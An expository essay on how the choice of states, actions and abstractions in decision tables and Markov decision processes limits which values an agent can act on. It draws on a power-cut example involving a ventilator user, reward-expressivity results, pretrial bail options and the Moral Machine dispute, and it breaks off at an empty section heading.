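# How the choice of states and actions shapes an agent's values

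## What are states, actions and abstractions, and how could they carry values?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, or a program that runs part of a power grid. Researchers study its choices using a model of the decision, which has a list of the situations that count as different, a list of the available actions, and a score for ranking the results. Arguments about whether an agent has good values are usually about the score. But someone has to draw up the two lists first, and they can leave a person out just as easily as the score can undervalue them. Philosophers, decision analysts and computer scientists have all studied how much the lists determine an agent's treatment of people, mostly with little contact between the fields.

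### Decision tables

The simplest model is a table. *Decision Problems* (Bradley, 2017) gives the example of someone who has an appointment and can walk or take a bus.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Arrive early, pay for a ticket (3) | Arrive late, pay for a ticket (0) |
| Walk | Arrive a little late, no ticket (1) | Arrive a little late, no ticket (1) |

Each row is an option open to the decision maker, each column is a state of the world, and each cell holds an outcome. The numbers in brackets are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person choosing. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, while walking has a certain utility of 1, so the bus is better. Walking is better if the probability of heavy traffic is more than two-thirds.

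Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the general rule. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome that the action produces in it:

EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) · u(Oᵢⱼ)

The states must form a partition, meaning that they don't overlap and together cover every possibility. This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in his 1954 theory separated outcomes (whatever the agent cares about) from states (whatever she cannot control). He defined an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state.

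The rule can be applied only after someone has drawn the table. The bus table could also have had a row for a taxi and a column for rain. Bradley advises including a feature if the choice is sensitive to it, and grants that this depends on what matters to the person deciding. Someone who hates getting wet, for example, will add the column for rain. So values affect the table before anyone assigns a utility. Whether the table also affects the values is harder to say.

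### Markov decision processes

A table describes a single choice. Most automated systems make long runs of choices, each of which changes the circumstances of the next, and the standard model for those is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, define it by four parts:

- S, a set of states;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), a transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
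- R(s, a), a reward function, which gives the immediate payoff of action a in state s.

A policy, π, is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Its value in a state is the reward the agent gets now plus the reward it can expect later:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. An agent that does not know T or R in advance can look for a good policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

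The word "state" has slightly different meanings in the two models. In Savage's table the agent has no control over the state, whereas in an MDP its actions move it from one state to another. In both, a state is a situation as described in the model, so two situations with the same description are one state to the agent.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. It gains one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. There are six possible policies (two choices in one state, three in the other). Sutton and Barto leave recharging out of the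 action set when the battery is high because it would "always be foolish". This reasonable judgment about what is worth doing enters the model through the list of actions, not through the reward function. The office workers appear in the model only as people who might bring the robot a can or rescue it.

The mathematics does not rule out a model that omits harm to someone. The "Markov" condition requires the current state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to later states and rewards. If neither reflects the harm, the condition does not require the model to include it. Sutton and Barto call the choice of representation "more art than science". In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are turns of the wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of muscle or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

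### State and action abstraction

Real offices and streets contain far more detail than any list of states can, so designers leave some of it out. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). One of Abel's examples is a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. A detailed model records the agent's position along and across the hallway, which gives N × M states if the hallway is N squares wide and M squares long. Position across the hallway doesn't matter for reaching the exit, so φ can drop it, leaving M states. The agent then receives φ(s) instead of s, so its policy assigns the same action to all the detailed states within an abstract state.

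Action abstraction does something similar for behaviour. A hiker heading back to camp could plan in single steps and tilts of the head, or in moves such as "cross the bridge". (Reinforcement learning researchers call one common kind of packaged behaviour an "option". This is a technical usage, and has little to do with the everyday sense of an alternative that someone could choose.)

Both kinds of abstraction are easy to overlook when they work well. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, with no specialist chess knowledge. But *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) points out that its designers gave it the board as an eight-by-eight grid of pieces and its actions as the legal moves. Human knowledge went into that formulation. A robot with a camera and a set of motors would have to work out for itself that the colour of the board is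 irrelevant.

Designers have little choice but to coarsen, because a detailed model can quickly have too many states to solve. Nashed and colleagues describe a power plant whose states record the price of electricity (low, normal or high), the demand in each neighbourhood, and whether the plant is meeting that demand. If demand has three levels, each met or unmet, every neighbourhood multiplies the number of states by six. A plant with twenty neighbourhoods then has 3 × 6²⁰ states, or about 11 quadrillion, not counting the excess power that the model also tracks. Adding one yes-or-no fact about each neighbourhood, such as whether anyone there relies on medical equipment at home, multiplies the total by about a million. The work of solving an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of recorded factors. Nashed and colleagues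 call the selection of factors a "dark art", and observe that published models often state the relevant variables without justifying them.

Neural networks can handle state spaces too large for a table and can learn their own compressed representation from raw camera images or sensor readings, but they still need abstraction. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should keep the movements of vehicles and pedestrians and discard the colour of the buildings. Too much information slows learning, but the agent can't learn the best policy if its representation leaves out too much.

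"Best" here means best by the reward function. Abel judges an abstraction by its value loss, which is the gap in the original reward between the best policy over the detailed states and the best policy that the coarse states allow. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that merging two households into one state counts as a perfect simplification if no reward ever depends on the difference between them, whatever that difference is.

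### The power cut

A simple example, adapted from the power-plant model of Nashed and colleagues, illustrates these definitions. A utility is short of power and must cut off one of two districts. Cutting off district A costs 10 and cutting off district B costs 12. These illustrative numbers represent whatever the utility counts, such as lost sales plus the labour of restoring supply. A resident may depend on a home ventilator, a machine that helps them breathe and needs electricity.

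The simplest version of this is an MDP with one state (shortage), two actions (cut A, cut B) and rewards of −10 and −12. A designer could add states to distinguish whether there is a ventilator user in A, in B or in neither. The designer could also add actions, since a control room can usually do something besides the two cuts. Either addition could leave the rewards of −10 and −12 unchanged.

Grid operators face this choice at full scale, where it is called load shedding, and engineers are automating it. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) presents a machine-learning method that picks the cuts within milliseconds while guarding against bias towards particular regions. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) argues that standard methods, though physically optimal, interrupt supply to some regions unfairly, and it adds an equity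 constraint. Both methods improve on considering cost alone, but they address fairness between places. A rule that evens out the hours of outage between districts gives no special priority to a household with a ventilator.

### Two senses of "values"

Whether the bare model of the power cut contains values depends on what "values" means. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that writers on AI ethics overuse the word and leave it ambiguous. An agent's values can be the objective someone writes down for it, which is the reward function or, in this case, the costs of 10 and 12. They can also be the pattern of whom and what its conduct protects, which an outsider could infer from a year of outage records without seeing the cost figures.

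An agent's aims and how it treats people can easily differ. A power company with a purely financial objective may spare ventilator users for years because they happen to live where cutting off power is expensive. Another may have a sincere written policy of putting vulnerable customers first but regularly cut them off because its database has no field that identifies them.

Most technical work focuses on the written objective. Knoks and Slavkovik say the usual thinking is roughly that moral good and evil are further goals, that goals go into the reward function, and that standard training then teaches the agent to pursue them. They think this is sensible but very general. They add that any sensible description of the situation must first separate the features that matter morally from those that do not. For someone deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders, it matters that people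 are dying, but not that the doctors are on average 179 cm tall. In an MDP, the designer does much of this sorting when choosing the states.

A reward function takes states and actions as its inputs, so harm to people can lower the reward only if the states include those people. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for example, describes an agent that receives a moral reward alongside the reward for its ordinary task in a small test environment with a bridge. The moral reward is defined over a state space extended to include each person's status.

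### Three claims and an obvious reply

To say that the choice of states and actions shapes an agent's values can mean several things, and they need different kinds of support.

The limit claim is that the representation restricts which objectives anyone can express and which policies the agent can follow. Abel points out that an agent cannot learn a good policy that it cannot represent. The support for this claim is largely mathematical.

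The influence claim is that a different representation leads to different choices even when the objective stays the same. Worked examples can show that this is possible, but experiments on people and machines are needed to find out how often it happens and how much it matters.

The constitution claim is the stronger claim that the way an agent divides up possibilities is itself part of what it values. Aronowitz argues for this in the case of human beings in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. Evidence about behaviour can't settle the issue alone, because the dispute is partly about what counts as valuing. One can accept the limit claim and reject this one. For example, a short menu limits what a diner can order, but the menu isn't part of the diner's tastes.

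The same states and actions can be paired with many opposed objectives. If we reverse the signs in the power-cut model, so that costs become gains, a utility company that minimises damage becomes a saboteur that maximises it, with no change to the states or actions. Konidaris relies on this freedom when modelling a general-purpose agent as a single MDP whose reward function varies with the task. The claim that the choice of states and actions completely fixes an agent's values is therefore stronger than the earlier claims and needs further argument.

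For any policy that assigns one action to each state, a designer can write a reward that makes it the best policy, by giving the agent a point whenever it does what the policy prescribes and nothing otherwise. The version of the power cut with three states (ventilator user in A, in B, or in neither) and two possible cuts has eight such policies. Two of them always spare the ventilator user and two always cut them off, and the states and actions favour neither pair.

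The representation therefore cannot fully determine an agent's values, but the reply applies only to objectives and policies that the model can represent. In the version with a single state, a saboteur could raise the utility's costs but could not single out the ventilator user for harm, just as the utility could not single them out for protection.

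## Can an agent care about a difference that its states do not record?

In the one-state version of the power cut, the utility could neither protect the ventilator user nor target them. This can be proved for any costs, even if nobody is indifferent to the user.

### Two situations in one state

If an abstraction φ maps two detailed situations, s₁ and s₂, to the same state, then π(φ(s₁)) = π(φ(s₂)) for any policy π over those states, so the agent does the same thing in both. If the policy is random, the agent has the same probability of taking each action in both. This is true for every reward function, because the argument doesn't depend on the reward.

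Now suppose the designer of the power-cut model does care about the ventilator user, and adds a penalty h, in the same units as the costs of 10 and 12, for cutting off their supply. In any shortage, the user is equally likely to be in district A or district B. The model has only one state, "shortage", so its rewards are averages over the two cases.

| | User in A | User in B | Average, if the model merges the two |
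|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A | −(10 + h) | −10 | −(10 + h/2) |
| Cut B | −12 | −(12 + h) | −(12 + h/2) |

The penalty makes both actions worse by h/2, so it cancels out. Cutting A is better by 2 whether h is zero or a million. The utility therefore always cuts A, and the ventilator loses power in half of all shortages.

If the model has a separate state for each case, the agent can compare the actions within each column. When the user is in B, cutting A costs less and harms nobody. When the user is in A, cutting B costs 12 and cutting A costs 10 + h, so the agent cuts B instead if h is greater than 2. In that case, nobody on a ventilator loses power, and the average cost rises from 10 to 11.

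The cancellation is exact only because the user is equally likely to be in A or B. If the user is in A with probability p, cutting B is the better choice under the merged model when (2p − 1)h is greater than 2. With p = 0.6, that happens when h exceeds 10. An agent with merged states can therefore respond to where harm falls on average, but it would then cut B at every shortage, including the 40% in which the user is in B.

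Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning in isolation. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they produce, so two reward functions that rank all policies identically mean the same thing. On this account, a utility function that heavily penalizes harm to the ventilator user and one that ignores it represent the same goal in the one-state model, because both rank cutting A above cutting B and there are no other policies to rank.

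Nashed and colleagues argue that ethical norms may require state factors that the task does not need. Without those factors, a policy cannot distinguish cases in which several actions are about equally good for the task but have very different ethical implications. The power cut is such a case, since 10 and 12 are nearly the same.

More accurate data does not necessarily help. In another of their examples, an automated power plant has the correct probability of a shortage in a neighbourhood, and cuts supply or raises prices there to balance the network. The probability may be high because the local infrastructure has long been neglected, and such neglect can correlate with race. If the states include the risk but not its cause, the plant cannot treat a neglected neighbourhood differently from one that simply uses a lot of power.

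A missing factor is also hard to find by inspecting the model. Nashed and colleagues mention ways to check a policy before deployment, such as looking at what it does in selected states or calculating the probability that a given neighbourhood loses power in the next year. But if the model doesn't include ventilator users, nobody can use it to calculate the probability that one of them loses power.

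### When merging is safe

Merging states is often harmless, and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which it does no harm. Li, Walsh and Littman set out five types of abstraction in 2006 and summarise them in a shorter paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*). The definitions use the Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

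| Type | Merges two states only if they share | Is the best coarse policy also optimal in the detailed model? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | rewards and transition probabilities for every action | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | the Q-value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | the Q-value of every action under the optimal policy | Yes |
| φ_a* | the best action and its Q-value | Yes |
| φ_π* | the best action | Not always |

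The conditions run from strictest to loosest. φ_π* can fail because two states may share a best action but differ in how good they are to be in. An agent that plans with the merged state gives both the same middling value, so it may head for the bad one or avoid the good one. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, converges to an optimal policy under the first three conditions, may not converge under φ_a*, and can settle on a suboptimal policy under φ_π*.

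All five conditions depend on the reward function. Suppose the reward in the power cut contains only the costs of 10 and 12, and today's cut doesn't affect where the user will be at the next shortage. Then the table's conditions don't distinguish "user in A" from "user in B", so all five types allow the merger, and the loss is zero. If the reward includes a penalty of h = 1, cutting A is still the best action in both states, so φ_π* allows the merger but the other four forbid it. If h is above 2, all five forbid it.

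A simplification can therefore preserve costs exactly while removing information about harm, and a test that checks only costs won't detect the loss. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who plans a route using a mental map without bicycle paths. Leaving out the paths doesn't affect the route, since cars can't use them. But a driver who wanted to avoid places where cyclists cross the road would need to put them back on the map.

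The timing of the merger also matters. If engineers simplify the states while the reward covers only cost, a penalty for harm added later will cancel out, as in the first table. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm for reusing abstractions that could run into this problem. It solves a sample of source problems, works out which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that matters in at least one. This rule is cautious, but if all the source problems are about cost, ventilator use will never count as relevant and the algorithm will drop it. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen features may not be sufficient if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual.

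### How much an approximate merger can cost

Exact matches between situations are rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied mergers of states that are only similar. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by no more than ε for any action. Then an agent that follows the best coarse policy instead of the best detailed one loses at most

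2ε / (1 − γ)²

in value, whichever state it starts from. The proof has three steps. First, Q-values in the coarse model are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The action that looks best in the coarse model is therefore within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best action, since the agent may overrate one and underrate the other. Finally, the agent can make this mistake again at every later step, which brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

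A similar bound holds for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. The loss is then at most 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states.

In practice these guarantees can be weak. With γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, no policy can be worth more than 20. The first bound is then 800ε, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.025. In a problem with 100 states, the second bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013.

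Mergers in their small test problems often did much better than this. In a grid of ten rows and four columns, where the agent earns a reward only by reaching the top, merging each row into a single state reduced 40 states to 10 without lowering performance. But in a problem about a taxi picking up and delivering passengers, the policy kept its full value only until ε was somewhere between 0.02 and 0.025, and then performance dropped sharply. Once the merged states lacked a fact essential to completing the job, the agent could no longer reach the goal, so it earned nothing.

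The bounds also depend on what the reward covers. Merging the two ventilator cases gives ε = 0 if the reward covers only cost. If the reward also includes a penalty of h = 1,000, the two states differ by h/(h + 2), or about 0.998 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Rewards have limits of their own, even when the states include everything relevant. Many researchers work from the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of it. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice provides. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step and not on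 earlier history. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- a partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as great, some as good and some as bad;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

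A reward expresses a task if the values it gives to policies or trajectories, measured from the starting state, match what Alice, who sets the task, wants. "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

Their smallest examples have two states and two actions, and so four policies. The power cut can be set up the same way, with the states "user in A" and "user in B", equally likely at every shortage, and the actions "cut A" and "cut B". Suppose an official considers three policies equally acceptable: always sparing the user, always cutting A, and always cutting B. The only unacceptable policy is to always cut the district the user is in.

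Always sparing the user and always cutting A differ only when the user is in A, so they have equal value only if cutting off a user in A earns as much reward as sparing them. Comparing always sparing the user with always cutting B shows that the same must be true of a user in B. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable one optimal too.

We can easily fix this case by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as they all beat the unacceptable one. If the agent gets a point for sparing the user in each state, the four policies score 2, 1, 1 and 0.

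The remedy does not work for another of their tasks. In the power cut, this task corresponds to a rule of impartiality: the utility may always cut A or always cut B, but the user's location must not affect the decision. There are four combinations of state and action. Together, the two acceptable policies use each combination once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies cannot both have a higher value than the unacceptable ones. Alice could reward one acceptable policy, such as always cutting A, but she cannot convey that either is acceptable.

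The agent in the one-state model follows this rule automatically, because its state doesn't record where the user is and its actions therefore can't depend on the user's location. Recording a difference lets an agent protect someone, but it can also make impartiality harder to specify through rewards.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the task becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The acceptable policies must have equal values, and they must beat their unacceptable neighbours, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, by some margin. Checking only the neighbours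 is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and this series of changes must pass through a neighbour. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the rewards that give the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

The algorithms run in polynomial time. But if rewards can take only a limited set of values, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Also, even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

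To find out whether inexpressible tasks are common, they drew 200 random tasks for each setting, where a task is a set of acceptable policies. The standard setting had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. A reward could express fewer of the tasks when the acceptable policies were less similar to one another, and more of them when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value. These results show that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, but a designer might come across them more or less often than the experiment suggests, because randomly chosen tasks may not resemble the ones people want done.

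A second experiment tested a reward produced by the algorithm. The agent had to cross a small grid that contained a fire, and 35% of the time it slipped sideways. Only two policies were acceptable, and both took extreme care near the fire. Over 50 runs, Q-learning with the algorithm's reward quickly learned to match one of these policies. With a conventional reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

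These results all take the states as given. A task here is a set or ranking of policies or trajectories, and both are defined in terms of the model's states. In the one-state power cut there are only two policies, and a reward can favour either one or neither. Every set of acceptable policies is therefore expressible, but only because the task of sparing the ventilator user cannot be formulated in this model. Abel and Ho informally restate the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. This example shows that their restatement is too strong. Abel and colleagues leave for future work the case in which Alice does not know how Bob represents the state.

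### Richer kinds of objective

Later work has described more exactly what a Markov reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

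- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

Their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same event t comes before two different histories. The event must multiply the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on t. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of event t followed by history h is

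u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

An event can add its own reward and make the future count for less, but it can't reverse the order of two possible futures.

A power company that wants to share the burden of power cuts between districts A and B violates this axiom. Suppose there are two shortages, and the company would rather cut each district once than cut either one twice. After cutting A it prefers to cut B, and after cutting B it prefers to cut A. Its preference for the second cut depends on the first, so no Markov reward in the one-state model can express this goal.

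Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent that pursues its own preferences from one that pursues the preferences of a designer, who may observe different things from the agent. The one-state power cut with penalty h is an example of the second. The designer knows when harm has occurred and can penalize it, but the agent observes only a shortage. The designer's goal may satisfy every axiom, but the agent still cannot act on the part that concerns the ventilator user.

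Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements on goals. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can encode a goal only if its outcomes are all comparable and commensurable. In the power cut, h sets an exchange rate between money and a stopped ventilator, and some people would deny that such a rate exists. Nashed and colleagues raise a similar concern about converting every good and bad outcome into the same unit.

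Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov reward, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares what such formalisms can express. Skalse and Abate have studied the limitations of Markov rewards for tasks with several objectives, tasks involving attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and Ho's list of more expressive goal languages includes constrained objectives, which set limits the agent must respect, and lexicographic ones, which put one goal strictly before another.

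None of these can restore a distinction that the agent has no access to. Suppose the utility adopts the lexicographic rule "first avoid harm to ventilator users, then minimise cost". In the one-state model, both cuts have a 50% chance of harming the user, so the first part of the rule ranks them equally. The utility then chooses by cost and cuts A, as before.

### Adding to the state

An obvious reply is that a designer can always add the missing difference to the state, or let the agent use its whole history. Mathematically, this is right. Bowling and colleagues show that if a preference satisfies the four standard axioms, a history-based reward can represent it without the fifth. The reward for each new event t after history h is simply the change it makes to the utility of the history:

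r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

However, calculating this can require a complete memory of everything that has happened, which no agent with limited resources may be able to keep. For example, with three possible observations and two actions, there are six combinations at each step and more than 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

A small amount of memory is often enough. For the utility that wants to share the burden, the state only has to include which district lost power last. Reward machines provide such memory systematically. A reward machine has a short list of internal states, rules for moving between them when certain statements become true, and a reward function for each move. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to collect gold or platinum and take it to a market, where it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The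 machine records which metal the agent has picked up, so the reward no longer depends on the rest of the history. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds the machine's state to the agent's own state, so any standard reinforcement learning method can handle the task.

But a reward machine needs some way to detect whether its statements are true, and memory can only preserve differences that the agent has had evidence of. Sometimes the agent gets that evidence by causing harm. Suppose the ventilator user stays in the same district all year, and the agent receives the penalty h after each harmful cut. An agent with memory can cut A at the first shortage, see whether the penalty arrives, and then avoid the user's district for the rest of the year. Half the time, that first cut shuts off the user's ventilator. From the second shortage onwards, the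 agent's average cost is 11 and nobody is harmed.

Recording the user's location from the start avoids this, but it has drawbacks, including steep growth in the number of states, as in the power-plant example. However, Nashed and colleagues note that adding possible values to existing factors increases the number of states only polynomially.

A larger state space also needs more data, because the agent has less experience of each state to learn from. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) describe a trade-off in which finer abstractions have less approximation error, since they can represent the situation more faithfully, but more estimation error.

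The record may also be wrong. If a register of ventilator users gives the right district nine times out of ten, and h is large, the agent will cut whichever district the register does not list. It will therefore cut the user's district one time in ten.

So the reply works for any difference that someone has thought of, can measure and is willing to pay for. The remaining difficulty is knowing what to add, and the reward function can help. If it includes the harm, half of the cuts to district A will cost 10 and the other half 10 + h, which gives an engineer a reason to look for a missing factor. If it includes only the utility's own costs, every cut to A will cost 10, and the model will appear complete.

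## What happens to moral choice when an option is left out?

An accurate register of ventilator users does not help a utility if every action it can take causes harm. Suppose the utility can only cut power to district A or district B. Each district has one ventilator user, the register lists both, and the penalty h for cutting off a user can be arbitrarily large. The total penalty is 10 + h for cutting A and 12 + h for cutting B. One of the two users loses power whatever the objective, because the model includes no other action.

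Now suppose a factory outside both districts would use less electricity in return for a payment. This costs 14 in total and harms nobody.

| | Cost if h = 0 | Cost if h = 3 | Cost if h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A | 10 | 13 | 1,010 |
| Cut B | 12 | 15 | 1,012 |
| Pay the factory | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Paying the factory is the best action whenever h is above 4. If the two cuts were the only options, a designer who set h at 1,000 and one who set it at zero would have built utilities that behaved identically. On Abel and Ho's account of what rewards mean, the two designers had written down the same goal, and adding the factory option made their goals different.

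An extra action can also make up for a missing state. In the one-state model with a single user, the penalty cancelled out because both cuts carried the same risk. Paying the factory carries no risk, so when h is above 8 it is better than cutting A, which costs 10 + h/2 on average. The utility then protects the user without knowing where they are. This is more expensive than recording the user's location, which avoided the harm at an average cost of 11.

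Adding an action never lowers the best score an ideal agent can reach, because the agent can ignore it, but it can still make people worse off. Suppose cutting A costs the utility 10, including 1 for phoning residents beforehand so that they can charge batteries or leave. If the action "cut A without warning" is added at a cost of 9, a utility that counts only its own costs will choose it.

### Prices, neighbourhoods and bail

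Nashed and colleagues point out that if their power-plant model had only high and low prices, the plant would sometimes charge customers more than necessary, because it could not choose the normal price when that would be best. If designers divide the area into fewer neighbourhoods, some people may lose power needlessly because the plant cannot limit a power cut to a smaller area. Prices and neighbourhoods are part of the state in this model, so simplifying the states also removes options.

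Nashed and colleagues note that the remedy in both cases is a more complex model, which takes more computation to solve. Their plant can raise or lower the price and can cut off any combination of neighbourhoods. With twenty neighbourhoods, it has 2 × 2²⁰ actions, or about 2.1 million. Merging the neighbourhoods into ten pairs reduces this to 2,048. Neither list includes a deal with a factory, so even a very long list of actions can omit the one that matters.

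In bail decisions, the list of options is short because of institutional habit. Courts in the United States decide whether to detain defendants before trial, and many consult an algorithm that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), by Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, counts the choice of available decisions among the assumptions that come before any measure of fairness. A system that considers only detention and release leaves out options such as text-message reminders and transport to the hearing.

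An example with invented numbers shows how much a missing option can matter. Let q be the probability that a defendant misses the hearing if released without support. Suppose a court assigns a loss of 100 to a missed hearing and 30 to detention. If it minimises expected loss, it detains anyone with q above 0.3. Now suppose the court can also offer reminders and transport, which add a loss of 5 but halve the chance of a missed hearing. Release with this support has an expected loss of 5 + 50q, which is lower than the loss from detention whenever q is below 0.5. The court therefore releases every defendant with q between 0.3 and 0.5, although its predictions and its valuation of each outcome haven't changed. Without the support option, it would detain a defendant whose true risk was 0.4 even if its predictions were perfect.

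### A third answer to crash dilemmas

A missing option can also mislead researchers studying what people value. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors saw pairs of unavoidable accidents involving a self-driving car and chose which of the two should happen. The accidents varied along nine dimensions, such as the number of victims and their age, gender, fitness and social status. From millions of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each dimension. They found preferences for saving the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status, among others.

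Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors could not ask for equal treatment. In their main study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of eight dimensions. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had only two answers to pick from, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

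When participants could choose only between two answers, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. After equal treatment was added as a third answer, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

"Treat equally" is a rule about which facts the car may use when it chooses a manoeuvre, not a third manoeuvre, because in any particular crash the car still has to hit someone. Bigman and Gray say that a car could follow the rule by ignoring gender, age and class or failing to detect them, much as the one-state utility is impartial because it contains no information about where the ventilator user is. The car would then need some other basis for its choice, such as the number of people it would save. In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993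 participants preferred to allow such a car on the road rather than one that also used personal features.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the original experiment in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They noted that the third answer was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it did not contain the word "kill". An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a further study of 843 people, where they reworded the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that support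 for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each dimension, whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones remained strong. For gender, fitness and two other dimensions whose effects had been weak in the original experiment, the most common answer was equality. The two sets of results clearly differed only for social status. People had favoured high-status characters when choosing between accidents, but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider.

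The findings on age are the hardest to reconcile, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The format may explain some of the difference. Someone with a slight preference for saving children could express it on a slider, but the three-answer question offered only equality or complete priority. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, which may have influenced where they left it. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may draw out different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled. If so, any list of answers helps determine which preference people report. Both research groups agree that the forced choices showed a bias about status that people rejected when they had the chance.

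### Which options come to mind

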